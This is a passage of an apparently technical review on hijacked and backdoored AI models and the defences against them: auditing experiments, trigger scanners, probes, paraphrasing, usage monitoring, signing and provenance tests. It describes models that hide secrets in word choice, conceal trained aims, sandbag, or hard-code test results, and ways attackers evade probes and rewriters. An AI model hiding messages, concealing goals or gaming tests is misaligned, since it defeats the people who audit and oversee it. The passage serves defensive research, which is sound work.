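The test also worked on two behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters trained, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour, and zero for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. Google's Gemma model, which tends to express distress, learned to do so more easily than two models without that tendency.

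The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to guess the behaviour, though an approximate guess can be enough. Kane and colleagues separated seven other models with hidden behaviours from a clean one using examples that were merely related to each behaviour. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. However, they chose these seven models partly because the behaviours were easy to see, and they have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

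### What auditors found and what they failed to recognise

An auditor would normally combine several tools, and two large experiments measured how well this works. The first, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Chatbots are often trained with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models have 52 flaws, all invented, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models. They also trained it to conceal this aim.

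Three teams had the model itself and a sample of its training data, and all three found its hidden aim. The fourth team could only send prompts through an interface and did not find it. The successful teams all found the few training documents that described the flaws. Some, including the fastest, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can interpret, while others tricked the model into revealing information. A simple search of the training data by meaning would have led the fastest team to the same answer.

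The result is encouraging for an owner who has the training data, but the training documents stated the secret outright, which Marks and colleagues say may have made the task unrealistically easy. Ditto's poisoned data does not explain the code. Auditors who could only send prompts also failed in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where some of the models concealed their abilities.

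The second experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), replaced human teams with an AI agent so that the researchers could repeat each audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russian interests, in 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, then trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool, but had no access to their training data. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

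| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model starts many varied texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the suspect writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes questions and the opening words of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
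| Changing the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Having a suspect model write the user's message can reveal what kind of user appeared in its training. One model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When it was made to write as the user, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigating it followed this clue. However, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two points against the versions that had learned to hide their behaviour best.

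The agent often had the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder identified a feature for programming-contest input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The transcripts contained direct descriptions of this, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may narrow this gap between having evidence and understanding it.

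### What might expose a hijacked translator

Ditto would be even harder to recognise. An auditor who submits a film review gets a plausible German translation, and even a reader who notices some clumsy grammar has no particular reason to suspect a code. The closest behaviour in AuditBench is a model that hides messages in its output as numerical character codes. Misplaced numbers are easier to spot than Ditto's indicator tokens, which are words that belong in the text.

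A defender who guesses the hidden task has an advantage, because Ditto works on unmodified inputs. The translation of any film review the defender submits should contain the code. The defender could translate several thousand reviews from a public dataset with both the suspect model and a clean translator, then train a simple classifier to predict from the stopwords in each translation whether the review was positive. Even the clean translator's output would contain some clues, since the German words for "not" and "but" are stopwords. But if the classifier did much better on the suspect model's translations, that model would probably be encoding the answer. The test would be less sensitive if the attacker had used verbs or nouns instead of stopwords, because they reveal more about sentiment even in a clean translation.

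If the defender has no guess about the hidden behaviour, activation matching looks the most promising of the published methods. The defender would train a clean translator to match the suspect model on ordinary text, then compare the two on many kinds of writing. If the code depends on the type of text, as the experiment with two attackers suggests, film reviews might stand out even though their translations look normal.

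This could go wrong in several ways. Honest training on film reviews could produce the same difference, so the defender would again need a film-review control. If the owner's ordinary text resembled the attacker's, the clean translator would learn the code too. Haselhorst and colleagues also compare activations before the model starts to write, while Ditto's code depends on the words the model chooses as it writes. Comparing the models during the translation might fix this last problem.

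An auditor using limited-parameter fine-tuning would not have the codebook and could not realistically guess it, because there are more than 10⁶⁸ ways to divide 232 stopwords into two equal sets. The auditor could instead invent a code and test whether the suspect model learns it faster than a clean translator does. Kane and colleagues' success with related examples gives some reason to try this, but an existing code might equally make a conflicting one harder to learn.

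Tools that extract training data might at least suggest where to look for hidden behaviour in a hijacked chat model. If a model sold as a translator of legal documents kept producing film reviews when made to write the user's message, its owner would have good reason to investigate their source.

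## Monitoring inputs, outputs and usage after deployment

An auditor who tests a model before release has to guess which inputs might trigger a hidden task. After deployment, the attacker usually supplies those inputs, because most hijacks are useless to an attacker who doesn't query the model. The owner can then monitor inputs, outputs and users, and can block or alter a request before it reaches the model.

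Researchers have tested some of these checks directly on hijacked image classifiers. For text models, the closest evidence comes from studies of backdoors and of models that leak secrets, so any conclusions about Ditto are inferences.

### Cleaning and scoring queries to image models

An attacker who has hijacked an image classifier still has to disguise each query by making small changes to a picture. Salem and colleagues tried to remove these changes with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. They trained the autoencoder on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and passed every query through it before classification.

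This stopped the attack, reducing its success to 11.1% for the hidden digit reader and 18.4% for the hidden face classifier, which is close to guessing. But the two classifiers also became less accurate on ordinary photographs, falling from 89.2% to 52.0% and from 85.9% to 44.3% respectively. Few owners would accept that loss to guard against an attack they have no evidence of.

Salem and colleagues also considered rejecting queries by the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how undecided the model is:

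*H* = −Σ *p_i* log *p_i*

Here *p_i* is the probability the model gives to class *i*. With ten classes, *H* is about 0.08 when the model puts 99% on one class and spreads the rest evenly, and 2.30 when it rates all ten equally. The values for clean and disguised pictures overlapped, so any useful threshold on *H* would also reject many clean pictures. The hijack had trained the model to answer disguised digits correctly, so it is not surprising that they didn't leave it clearly more undecided than clean pictures did. An owner would also need examples of the attacker's queries to choose the threshold.

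### A hijack that leaves the model unchanged

The other direct tests come from federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a few participants, who train it on their own data and return the changes. The server then averages these changes. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* simulated 50 participants, one of them an attacker, over 200 rounds.

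Hijacking by poisoning failed in this setting. The attacker submitted the poisoned update at round 150, and the final model succeeded at the hidden task only 5% to 22% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers say this is because later updates from honest participants weakened the hijack. They measured success only in the final model, so the results don't show how strong the hijack was at first. The shared model's accuracy also dipped when the attacker submitted the update, and a server could notice that.

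The researchers therefore designed HijackFL, which resembles adversarial reprogramming and leaves the weights alone. The attacker takes part honestly in the training and uses their copy of the model to compute one pattern, called a cloak, for each class of the hijacking task. The cloak *δ_h* for class *h* minimises

Dist(Φ(*x_h* ⊕ *δ_h*), Φ_*y*) + 1.2 × Dist(Φ(*x_other* ⊕ *δ_h*), Φ_*reserve*)

where Φ stands for the features that the model extracts and ⊕ for an equal blend of picture and cloak. The first term pulls pictures of class *h* towards the features of one original class, *y*. The second pulls pictures of every other class towards a single reserve class. To read a handwritten digit, the attacker submits it once with each cloak. The matching cloak should produce its own class, and the rest should produce the reserve class.

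With nine kinds of digit, HijackFL needs nine queries per picture. It classified 92.75% of the digits correctly using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In seven other combinations of network, original task and hijacking task, success ranged from 51% to 80%. The attack leaves no trace in the training data or weights, so the owner can detect it only from the queries.

One defence examines the nine related queries as a batch. The owner extracts each picture's features and measures their distance from a typical example of each class. If exactly one picture lies far from a class, the detector flags the batch. This cut the attack's success rate from 92.75% to 11.64% in one combination, and to between 10% and 12% in the other seven.

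The detector works only if the related queries arrive together. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could send them at different times, and that real traffic would mix them with ordinary pictures. They give no false positive rate because, they say, the detector does not affect normal use. That seems optimistic, since a customer who submitted eight photographs of cats and one of a lorry might also produce a batch with a single picture far from the "cat" class.

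The researchers also tried feature squeezing, an existing defence that compares the model's answer to a picture with its answer to a simplified copy. If the two answers differ by more than a threshold, the defence rejects the picture. The table gives accuracy on the original task followed by attack success, for ResNet-18:

| Original task | Hijacking task | No defence | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
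|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 88.0% / 92.8% | 57.4% / 12.2% | 86.4% / 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 88.0% / 75.5% | 57.8% / 12.7% | 86.3% / 71.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 100 kinds of object | Handwritten digits | 54.6% / 79.8% | 23.9% / 11.8% | 49.7% / 57.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 100 kinds of object | Traffic signs | 54.6% / 67.3% | 24.0% / 12.1% | 49.7% / 55.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the strict threshold stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while the loose one preserved accuracy but missed the attack. The loose threshold was more effective against digits hidden in TinyImageNet, lowering attack success by 22 points and accuracy by about five. The researchers tested only these two thresholds, one very sensitive and one very tolerant, so a value between them might work better.

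All of these defences rely on an artificial pattern in the query. Ditto's queries contain none, so a text version of the autoencoder would probably fail. If the owner paraphrased each query before translating it, a positive film review would still be positive, and the hijacked model could still encode the answer.

### Scanning prompts for a trigger

For text models, one kind of monitor looks for prompts that activate a backdoor. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, designed one for people who download a LoRA adapter from a stranger and add it to a base model they trust. The adapter changes a layer's output from *W*₀*h* to

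*W*₀*h* + (*α*/*r*)*BAh*

where *h* is the layer's input and *W*₀ holds the frozen weights. Matrix *A* compresses the input to *r* numbers, matrix *B* expands them again, and *α* sets the strength of the change. LoRAScan monitors the compressed result *Ah*, where the adapter's effect has not yet mixed with the base model's much larger output.

An adapter adds a pair of these matrices at many sites in the network. For each site *m* that it monitors, LoRAScan scores a prompt *x* by

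*s_m*(*x*) = *M* log(1 + *M*/*ā*)

where *M* is the largest size that *Ah* reaches at any token of the prompt, and *ā* is its average size over all the tokens. The score is high when the adapter reacts strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest. For example, if *Ah* has size 1 at each of ten tokens, the score is 0.69. If it has size 5 at one token and 1 at the other nine, the score is 7.60.

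Before deployment, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through the model and keeps the 5% of sites where the score varied least. This selection matters, because the monitor caught only 54.94% of triggered prompts with a random 5% of sites and 81.24% with all of them. LoRAScan then puts the scores from the chosen sites on a common scale and averages them. It rejects any prompt whose average exceeds the median for the 40 ordinary prompts by more than 4.45 times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect.

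Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters for five chat models, with about 12,500 triggered prompts and as many clean ones. It rejected 98.49% of the triggered prompts and 3.41% of the clean ones. ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, rejected 72.10% of the triggered prompts and 5.61% of the clean ones.

They also compared it with two monitors that examine the model's behaviour. ConfGuard watches for a run of output tokens that the model predicts with unusual confidence. BEAT attaches the prompt to a harmful question and measures how much the model's tendency to refuse changes. Each cell below gives the share of triggered prompts caught, then the share of clean prompts wrongly flagged, as a range across the five models:

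| Monitor | Backdoor bypasses safety training | Backdoor adds negative phrases | Backdoor refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 95–100% / 0–3% | 95–100% / 2–7% | 97–100% / 1–4% |
| ONION | 67% / 2% | 73% / 6.5% | 74% / 6.5% |
| ConfGuard | 9–39% / 40–64% | 0–21% / 32–82% | 100% / 6–12% |
| BEAT | 3–94% / 0–1% | 0–31% / 1–10% | 0% / 8–14% |

ConfGuard did well only on refusals, which tend to use the same predictable phrases. ONION gave the same result for every model because it analyses only the prompt. LoRAScan took about 30 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 59 for ConfGuard and 163 for BEAT.

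If the scores of clean prompts followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have a false positive rate of about 0.1%, but the actual rate was about 3.4%. One likely reason is that 40 prompts are too few to show how high clean prompts can score. At this rate, a service that handles 10,000 harmless prompts a day would wrongly reject about 340 of them. Obidov and colleagues also note that an attacker might train the adapter to smooth out its spikes, but they did not test this.

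LoRAScan would probably miss Ditto. A sharp spike at one or two tokens seems unlikely, because a film review has no trigger word for the adapter to react to and its sentiment may depend on the whole sentence. LoRAScan also finishes before the model starts to generate text, while Ditto's indicator tokens appear only in the output. ONION is unlikely to flag a fluent sentence, ConfGuard relies on the output being predictable, and BEAT relies on a change in refusals that a translation model would not be expected to show.

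A test with a topic as the trigger would have been more informative, since Ditto seems to respond to the type of text. Virtual Prompt Injection, one of the five attacks in the benchmark, originally used a topic as its trigger, but the version in these experiments used a phrase.

### Secrets hidden in ordinary answers

If the queries look normal, the owner can examine the answers. The best-studied case is TrojanStego, an attack by Meier and colleagues in which a model leaks a secret from its prompt through its choice of words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an identification number, and the attack treats odd numbers as 1 and even numbers as 0. A four-letter password becomes 32 bits, which the model encodes in the next 32 tokens of its answer to the user's question.

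TrojanStego's code is much denser than Ditto's, because it puts one bit in every token, whereas Ditto spreads a single positive-or-negative label over a whole sentence. This density makes TrojanStego fragile. The best model's success rate was 87% on the kinds of prompt it had trained on, but fell to 56% on unfamiliar prompts. Surrounding the secret with a long passage of other text cut the share of correct bits from 96% to 71%. An attacker who can collect several answers can do better. A majority vote over three answers raised one model's success rate from 78% to 97%.

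The code also interferes with tasks that leave little freedom in the wording. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow exact instructions about format, performance fell by up to 19.4% for one fully fine-tuned model and 55.3% for the other. An owner who tested a model only on general knowledge could miss this drop. A similar test would probably not expose Ditto, because translation allows more freedom than strict formatting rules do, and Ditto uses far less of that freedom than the code does.

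People were fairly good at spotting TrojanStego's outputs. Meier and colleagues showed three annotators 100 pairs of answers, each with one from a compromised model, and 200 single answers, half of them compromised. By majority vote, the annotators picked the compromised answer in 86% of pairs for one model and 91% for the other. On single answers, they were right 80% and 79% of the time, respectively. Odd spellings and capital letters made many answers recognisable, because the model sometimes had to avoid the natural token.

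The paper's abstract nevertheless says the attack can evade human detection. The argument is that the annotators knew some answers were compromised, while ordinary users would have no reason to look. That is fair for a casual reader but not for an owner checking a suspect model. If the model puts the code in every answer, the owner can combine evidence from 50 answers, so 80% accuracy on each would be plenty. Ditto is harder to check this way because the code may appear only in the attacker's kind of text.

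Automatic checks have had mixed results. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, found that a simple classifier could learn TrojanStego's odd-even rule perfectly from examples. They then built a harder-to-decode version that assigns each token a 0 or 1 according to which side of a random plane it falls on in the model's internal map of word meanings. Only the attacker knows where the plane is. Models also often learned the new version more easily. For one version of Llama, the share of secrets transmitted without error rose from 17% to 30%.

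Westphal and colleagues argue that general output statistics cannot reliably expose such codes. A defender could measure how far the suspect model's word probabilities have moved from the base model's, but benign fine-tuning moves them too. In their experiments, the shifts stayed within the range they consider typical of heavy fine-tuning.

By one calculation, a model could in theory hide ten bits per token with a very small shift in its token probabilities (a KL divergence of about 0.026). This is doubtful, because ten bits require 1,024 groups of tokens, and the calculation assumes that the second most likely token always belongs to the group the code needs. If the groups were random, that would happen only about once in a thousand tokens, and promoting a less likely token would take a larger shift. The accompanying experiments hid only one bit per token.

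Their alternative is a probe, a simple model used to recover the secret from the suspect model's activations. When the defender knew the code, probes on the final layer usually recovered 95% to 100% of the bits from compromised models, compared with about 60% from clean ones. Probes could also detect the secret when the defender did not know the code, although the difference between compromised and clean models was less clear when one model was fully fine-tuned. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) later found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that an attacker can train a model to evade such probes, but that a specially built set of test prompts made detection possible again.

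Probes need access to the model's activations, which a provider has but a customer usually does not. To detect Ditto, the defender would also have to guess what to probe for. Even if they guessed sentiment, the probe might also succeed on a clean translator, since translating a review well requires some information about whether it is favourable. A useful test would measure how much more clearly the suspect model represents sentiment than a clean translator does, particularly when selecting stopwords.

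### Rewriting the output

An owner can also disrupt a hidden code without finding it, by having a second model rewrite each answer before the customer receives it. In Ditto, the attacker reads the label from the balance between two sets of stopwords, so a rewriter that replaces some of these words weakens the signal.

In a hypothetical example, a translation contains nine indicator tokens, each with a 70% chance of belonging to the correct set. An attacker who picks the set with more tokens is right about 90% of the time. If the rewriter replaces half of the tokens with indicators chosen at random, the chance for each token falls to 60% and the attacker is still right about 73% of the time. The rewriter would have to replace all of them to make the attacker do no better than guessing.

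Light editing would leave much of the code in place. Ditto ignores word order, so rearranging a sentence doesn't change the count, and each new word adds at most one vote. A real rewriter might also keep many of the original stopwords, because German grammar often requires them.

TrojanStego is far easier to disrupt because it depends on the exact sequence of tokens. Each replaced token has a 50% chance of flipping a bit. If a rewriter replaced 10% of the tokens, all 32 bits would survive only about 19% of the time, and a single inserted token would shift the position of every bit after it. Meier and colleagues call paraphrasing an effective defence for this reason. They also found that when the model repeats the secret, the attacker can start reading later in the answer. One version of Llama still had 95.8% of its bits correct after the first 64 tokens. The rewriter has to change the whole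 text because an untouched stretch of 32 tokens can be enough to reveal the secret.

Si and colleagues tested only ONION against Ditto, so the effect of rewriting on Ditto's success rate is an estimate. The drawbacks are easier to predict. Running a second model on every request adds expense and delay, and the rewriter can introduce mistakes. A rewriter given only the German cannot check its version against the English. If it is given both, it does much of the translator's job, and an owner who trusts it might do better to use it as the translator.

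The attacker can counter a rewriter that makes different choices each time by submitting the same review repeatedly and counting the stopwords across all the answers. The random replacements would tend to cancel out, leaving the original code. The owner could store each rewritten answer and return it whenever the same text came in, but the attacker could then vary the text slightly. Both methods require more queries, which makes the attacker's use of the service easier to notice.

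### Watching how people use the service

Providers already have reasons to watch for unusual use, including attacks in which someone copies a model by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists query monitoring and access limits among the protections against these attacks. But an attacker who wants to copy a model may choose queries that probe its weak points, whereas a Ditto attacker can send ordinary reviews. The closest direct evidence on hijacking comes from the HijackFL detector, which worked when related queries arrived together.

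High volume is probably the best sign that an attacker is using a hijacked model to avoid paying for another service. Si and colleagues cite a Google price of $5 for predictions on 1,000 text records. At that rate, an attacker would have to classify a million reviews through a free translator to avoid a $5,000 bill. Someone who sends only 100 a day to avoid attention saves 50 cents a day. A simple daily limit can therefore make the attack hardly worth the trouble, even if the owner never discovers the hidden task. If the service charges for each translation, the attacker has even less to gain.

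Usage limits do much less to prevent the other harm, the owner being blamed for an illegal or unethical service, because that could happen after a few hundred queries. An attacker can also divide a large job among many accounts, so the owner would need to look for similar traffic across accounts as well as heavy use of a single account.

The topic of the queries can help detect hijacking when the service has a narrow purpose. Thousands of film reviews would stand out at a service that translates legal contracts, but not at a general translation service, where a film distributor might have good reason to send them. HijackFL is easier to detect from repetition than Ditto, which needs only one query per text unless the owner's rewriting forces the attacker to send more.

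These signs can help the owner decide what to test, though none of them shows that a model is hijacked. Suppose one account sends 20,000 short reviews in a week. The owner could use those reviews to run the stopword test suggested earlier for auditors, trying obvious properties such as sentiment, topic and length. If the account belongs to an attacker, the reviews are the right kind of text for the test. However, the owner must keep customers' texts long enough to examine them, which a service that handles confidential documents may have promised not to do.

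Usage monitoring also depends on the attacker using the service. In the attack that Meier and colleagues describe, a company runs the compromised model on its own computers and publishes the model's output. The attacker can collect the secrets by reading the company's public reports, without querying the model.

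## Verifying where a model came from and whether it has changed

A defender may not need to find a hidden task if they can show that nobody had a chance to plant one. This requires provenance, evidence of a model's origin and history. Provenance checks are good at catching changes to a finished model, but much less effective against a hijack that was already there when the publisher released it.

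### An altered model under a lookalike name

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, an algorithm that edits a model's weights to replace a single association, to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

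The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen differed from the original's by only 0.1%, which is unsurprising because ToxiGen tests for toxic language, not knowledge of moon landings. A site screening uploads with that benchmark would therefore have accepted the model. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the two researchers went public.

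A hijacker could distribute a model in the same way as PoisonGPT, which was not itself a hijack because it gave the attacker no second task to use. The user would have to check who published the files and whether they are the files that the publisher released.

### How a signature check works

Digital signatures address both questions. They rely on cryptographic hashes, short numbers calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

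Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed with industry partners. A check works like this:

1. The publisher calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and configuration files.
2. The publisher's software puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds.
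3. The publisher releases the signature file alongside the model.
4. The user's software confirms that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.
5. The software recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

Publishers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, an open-source signing system. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to the publisher's login and records the signing in a public log. When users verify the model, they specify whose signature they expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address.

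A signature check may not catch a lookalike name. If the owner of the "EleuterAI" account had signed PoisonGPT, the signature would have been valid for that account, and a user who copied the expected identity from the fake page would have seen the check succeed.

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google has built a prototype for its model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload.

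Signature checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual job. Red Hat ships a tool that automates part of it, but an operator has to mark which deployments it should check. Speed is little obstacle, since hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards. Even after a check, another program with access to the files could change them before the model loads.

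### What a signature catches and what it misses

Suppose a company trains a clean English-to-German translator and signs it. An attacker then breaks into the download server and replaces the weights with a version hijacked by Ditto. The new weights have a different hash, so the check fails. Without the company's key, the attacker can't sign a new manifest as the company, and can only remove the signature or sign under another name. Users who require the company's signature will reject the hijacked model, even if they don't know how Ditto works or what task it hides.

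Now suppose the attacker slipped Ditto's poisoned examples into the company's training data. The company then trains the translator, finds it performs well, and signs it. Every hash matches because the hijacked weights are the ones the company meant to release.

The same reasoning gives the likely result for other attacks. These are inferences from how signing works, since none of the work on signing tested a hijacked model.

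| What the attacker does | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Replaces the weights after signing | Fails |
| Publishes an altered copy under a lookalike name and signs it | Succeeds for the lookalike, fails for the real publisher |
| Poisons the training data before the owner trains and signs | Succeeds |
| Trains a hijacked model as a contractor and signs it | Succeeds for the contractor |
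| Changes a file that the manifest leaves out | Succeeds |

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, acknowledges in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that a signature does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data.

Publishers often sign a model's weights but not its templates, the files that arrange a user's message into the form the model expects (last row of the table). *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that exploits this and notes that signing and checking the whole package would prevent it.

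### Copies that nobody signed

Many people run quantized copies of a model instead of the files that the original publisher signed. To make these copies, someone rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models now shape a meaningful portion of what typical users can run.

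Whoever makes a quantized copy of a model, by rounding its weights, can sign the copy, but the signature does not link it to the original. A dishonest person could add a backdoor during the rounding and still produce a valid signature. Someone else could check the copy by repeating the rounding and comparing hashes. However, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models and found that none recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to reproduce the file from the record alone.

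Better records would solve much of this problem. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. They matched seven exactly on one type of processor after supplying two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact rounding recipe. But an exact match shows only that the copy is faithful to the original, so it would not expose a hijack in the original weights.

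### Records of the data and the training run

A publisher can also sign attestations, which are statements about how they made the model. One attestation might list the hashes of the training datasets and identify the training program, and another might give the model's score on a benchmark. An AI bill of materials collects this kind of information in one inventory, just as a software bill of materials lists a program's components.

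Such records could help against Ditto in three ways, although no experiment has tried them:

- If someone adds poisoned examples after the owner has approved a dataset, its hash will no longer match.
- If the records show which website supplied each translation pair, the owner can compare stopword frequencies between sites, as suggested earlier for filtering.
- If an investigator later discovers that one source was poisoned, the owner can find every model that trained on it.

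CoSAI similarly argues that auditors could trace a biased model's history back to a faulty data source. However, none of these records identifies poisoned examples. If the poisoned examples were in the dataset when the owner approved it, the model will be hijacked even though the record is accurate.

A record is also only as reliable as the people and systems behind it. CoSAI phrases each claim "as attested by identity A" and leaves users to decide whether they trust A. Users also have to trust the service that confirmed A's identity and the computers that produced the record. An insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing it as early as possible and again at publication.

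A dishonest contractor, like the one in He and colleagues' scenario, is a harder problem because they could leave the hijacking data out of the record. The client cannot easily check the record by repeating the training. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that training a large model twice would often cost too much.

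Trusted execution environments partly solve this problem. These protected areas of a processor can sign a record of which program ran on which inputs. If the contractor had to train the model inside one, they could not hide a dataset from the record, provided that the client trusts the hardware and its manufacturer. The client would still have to inspect the data for poison. When OpenSSF introduced its signing format in June 2025, fields for training data and other details were planned but not yet included.

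### Testing whether one model derives from another

A customer who can reach a model only through a paid interface cannot hash its files, but can compare its answers with those of a known model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this approach to test whether one model is a modified version of another, for instance when a company suspects that a competitor has fine-tuned the company's model without permission.

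The tester sends both models the same *T* short prompts, chosen at random from ones with no obvious continuation, and compares the first token of each answer. The similarity is the share of prompts on which the tokens match:

*μ* = (1/*T*) Σ_*j* **1**[*f*(*x_j*) = *g*(*x_j*)]

Here *f* is the suspected parent, *g* is the model under test, and the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester calculates the same share for a set of control models that are not ancestors of *g*. The tester concludes that *g* derives from *f* only if *f* matches *g* significantly more often than every control does. The Holm–Bonferroni correction makes the threshold for significance stricter to account for the number of comparisons.

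In an invented example with 3,000 prompts, the suspected parent matches 40% of the answers and the closest control matches 30%. The difference is about eight standard errors, far more than chance would produce. If the parent matched only 31%, the difference would be less than one standard error and the test would not indicate a relationship.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. It was similarly accurate with only 500 prompts when they chose prompts on which models tend to disagree. Accuracy also depended heavily on the controls. With only four random controls on the more varied collection of models, less than 10% of the reported relationships were real. They did not test the method against people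 who deliberately disguise a model's origin.

The test would offer little protection from hijacking, because a hijacked model usually has the ancestry that its owner claims. A translation model that learned Ditto's code while being fine-tuned from BART still descends from BART, and an accurate test should confirm this. The test would be more useful after someone discovered a hijacked base model, since an organisation could use it to find models derived from that base and check them for the same hidden task.

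### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A customer may also want to know whether a service is running exactly the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of its answers with a sample from a trusted copy. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = *E*[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + *E*[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2*E*[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

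where *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the service, and *E* means the average. The function *k* measures how many positions in two answers contain the same token. If the models are the same, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and the statistic should be close to zero.

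For example, suppose that two answers from the trusted copy share 20 tokens on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service share only 17 on average, the statistic before scaling is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this value, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating the statistic after each shuffle.

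With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected rounded weights and watermarked outputs about three quarters of the time (a median power of 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for no more than a dollar each. The answers from 11 of them differed from those of Meta's published weights. A difference is not evidence of an attack, since a provider might have rounded the weights to save money.

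In the experiment most relevant to hijacking, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of code, then tested it with passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the training data. If this carries over to hijacks, a customer could detect that a provider had replaced a clean model with a hijacked one, without guessing the hidden task or sending any text related to it. There seem to be no published tests of this.

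The customer needs a trusted copy of the same model. If the publisher's own release contains the hijack, the trusted copy contains it too, and the two samples will match. A clean translator that the customer trained separately would not work as a substitute, because separately trained models answer differently even when neither is hijacked.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power stayed below 20% when a provider served rounded versions of smaller models, and that differences in the software running a model could cause false alarms. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions at the edge of the official model's knowledge, where other models tend to answer differently. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller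 with the official service using only queries, while *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that an agent chooses.

Methods that catch model substitutions may not catch a hijacked version of the correct model. The clearest example is *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), which defines a model's identity as its family and size, so a hijacked fine-tune of a Llama model counts as the same model as a clean one of the same size.

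### Malicious code is a different problem

Sites that share models also scan them for malware, and a user could easily mistake a clean scan for evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. The scanners look for programs inside the model file, because some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can run code as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or take control of the computer, even if the file contains no working model.

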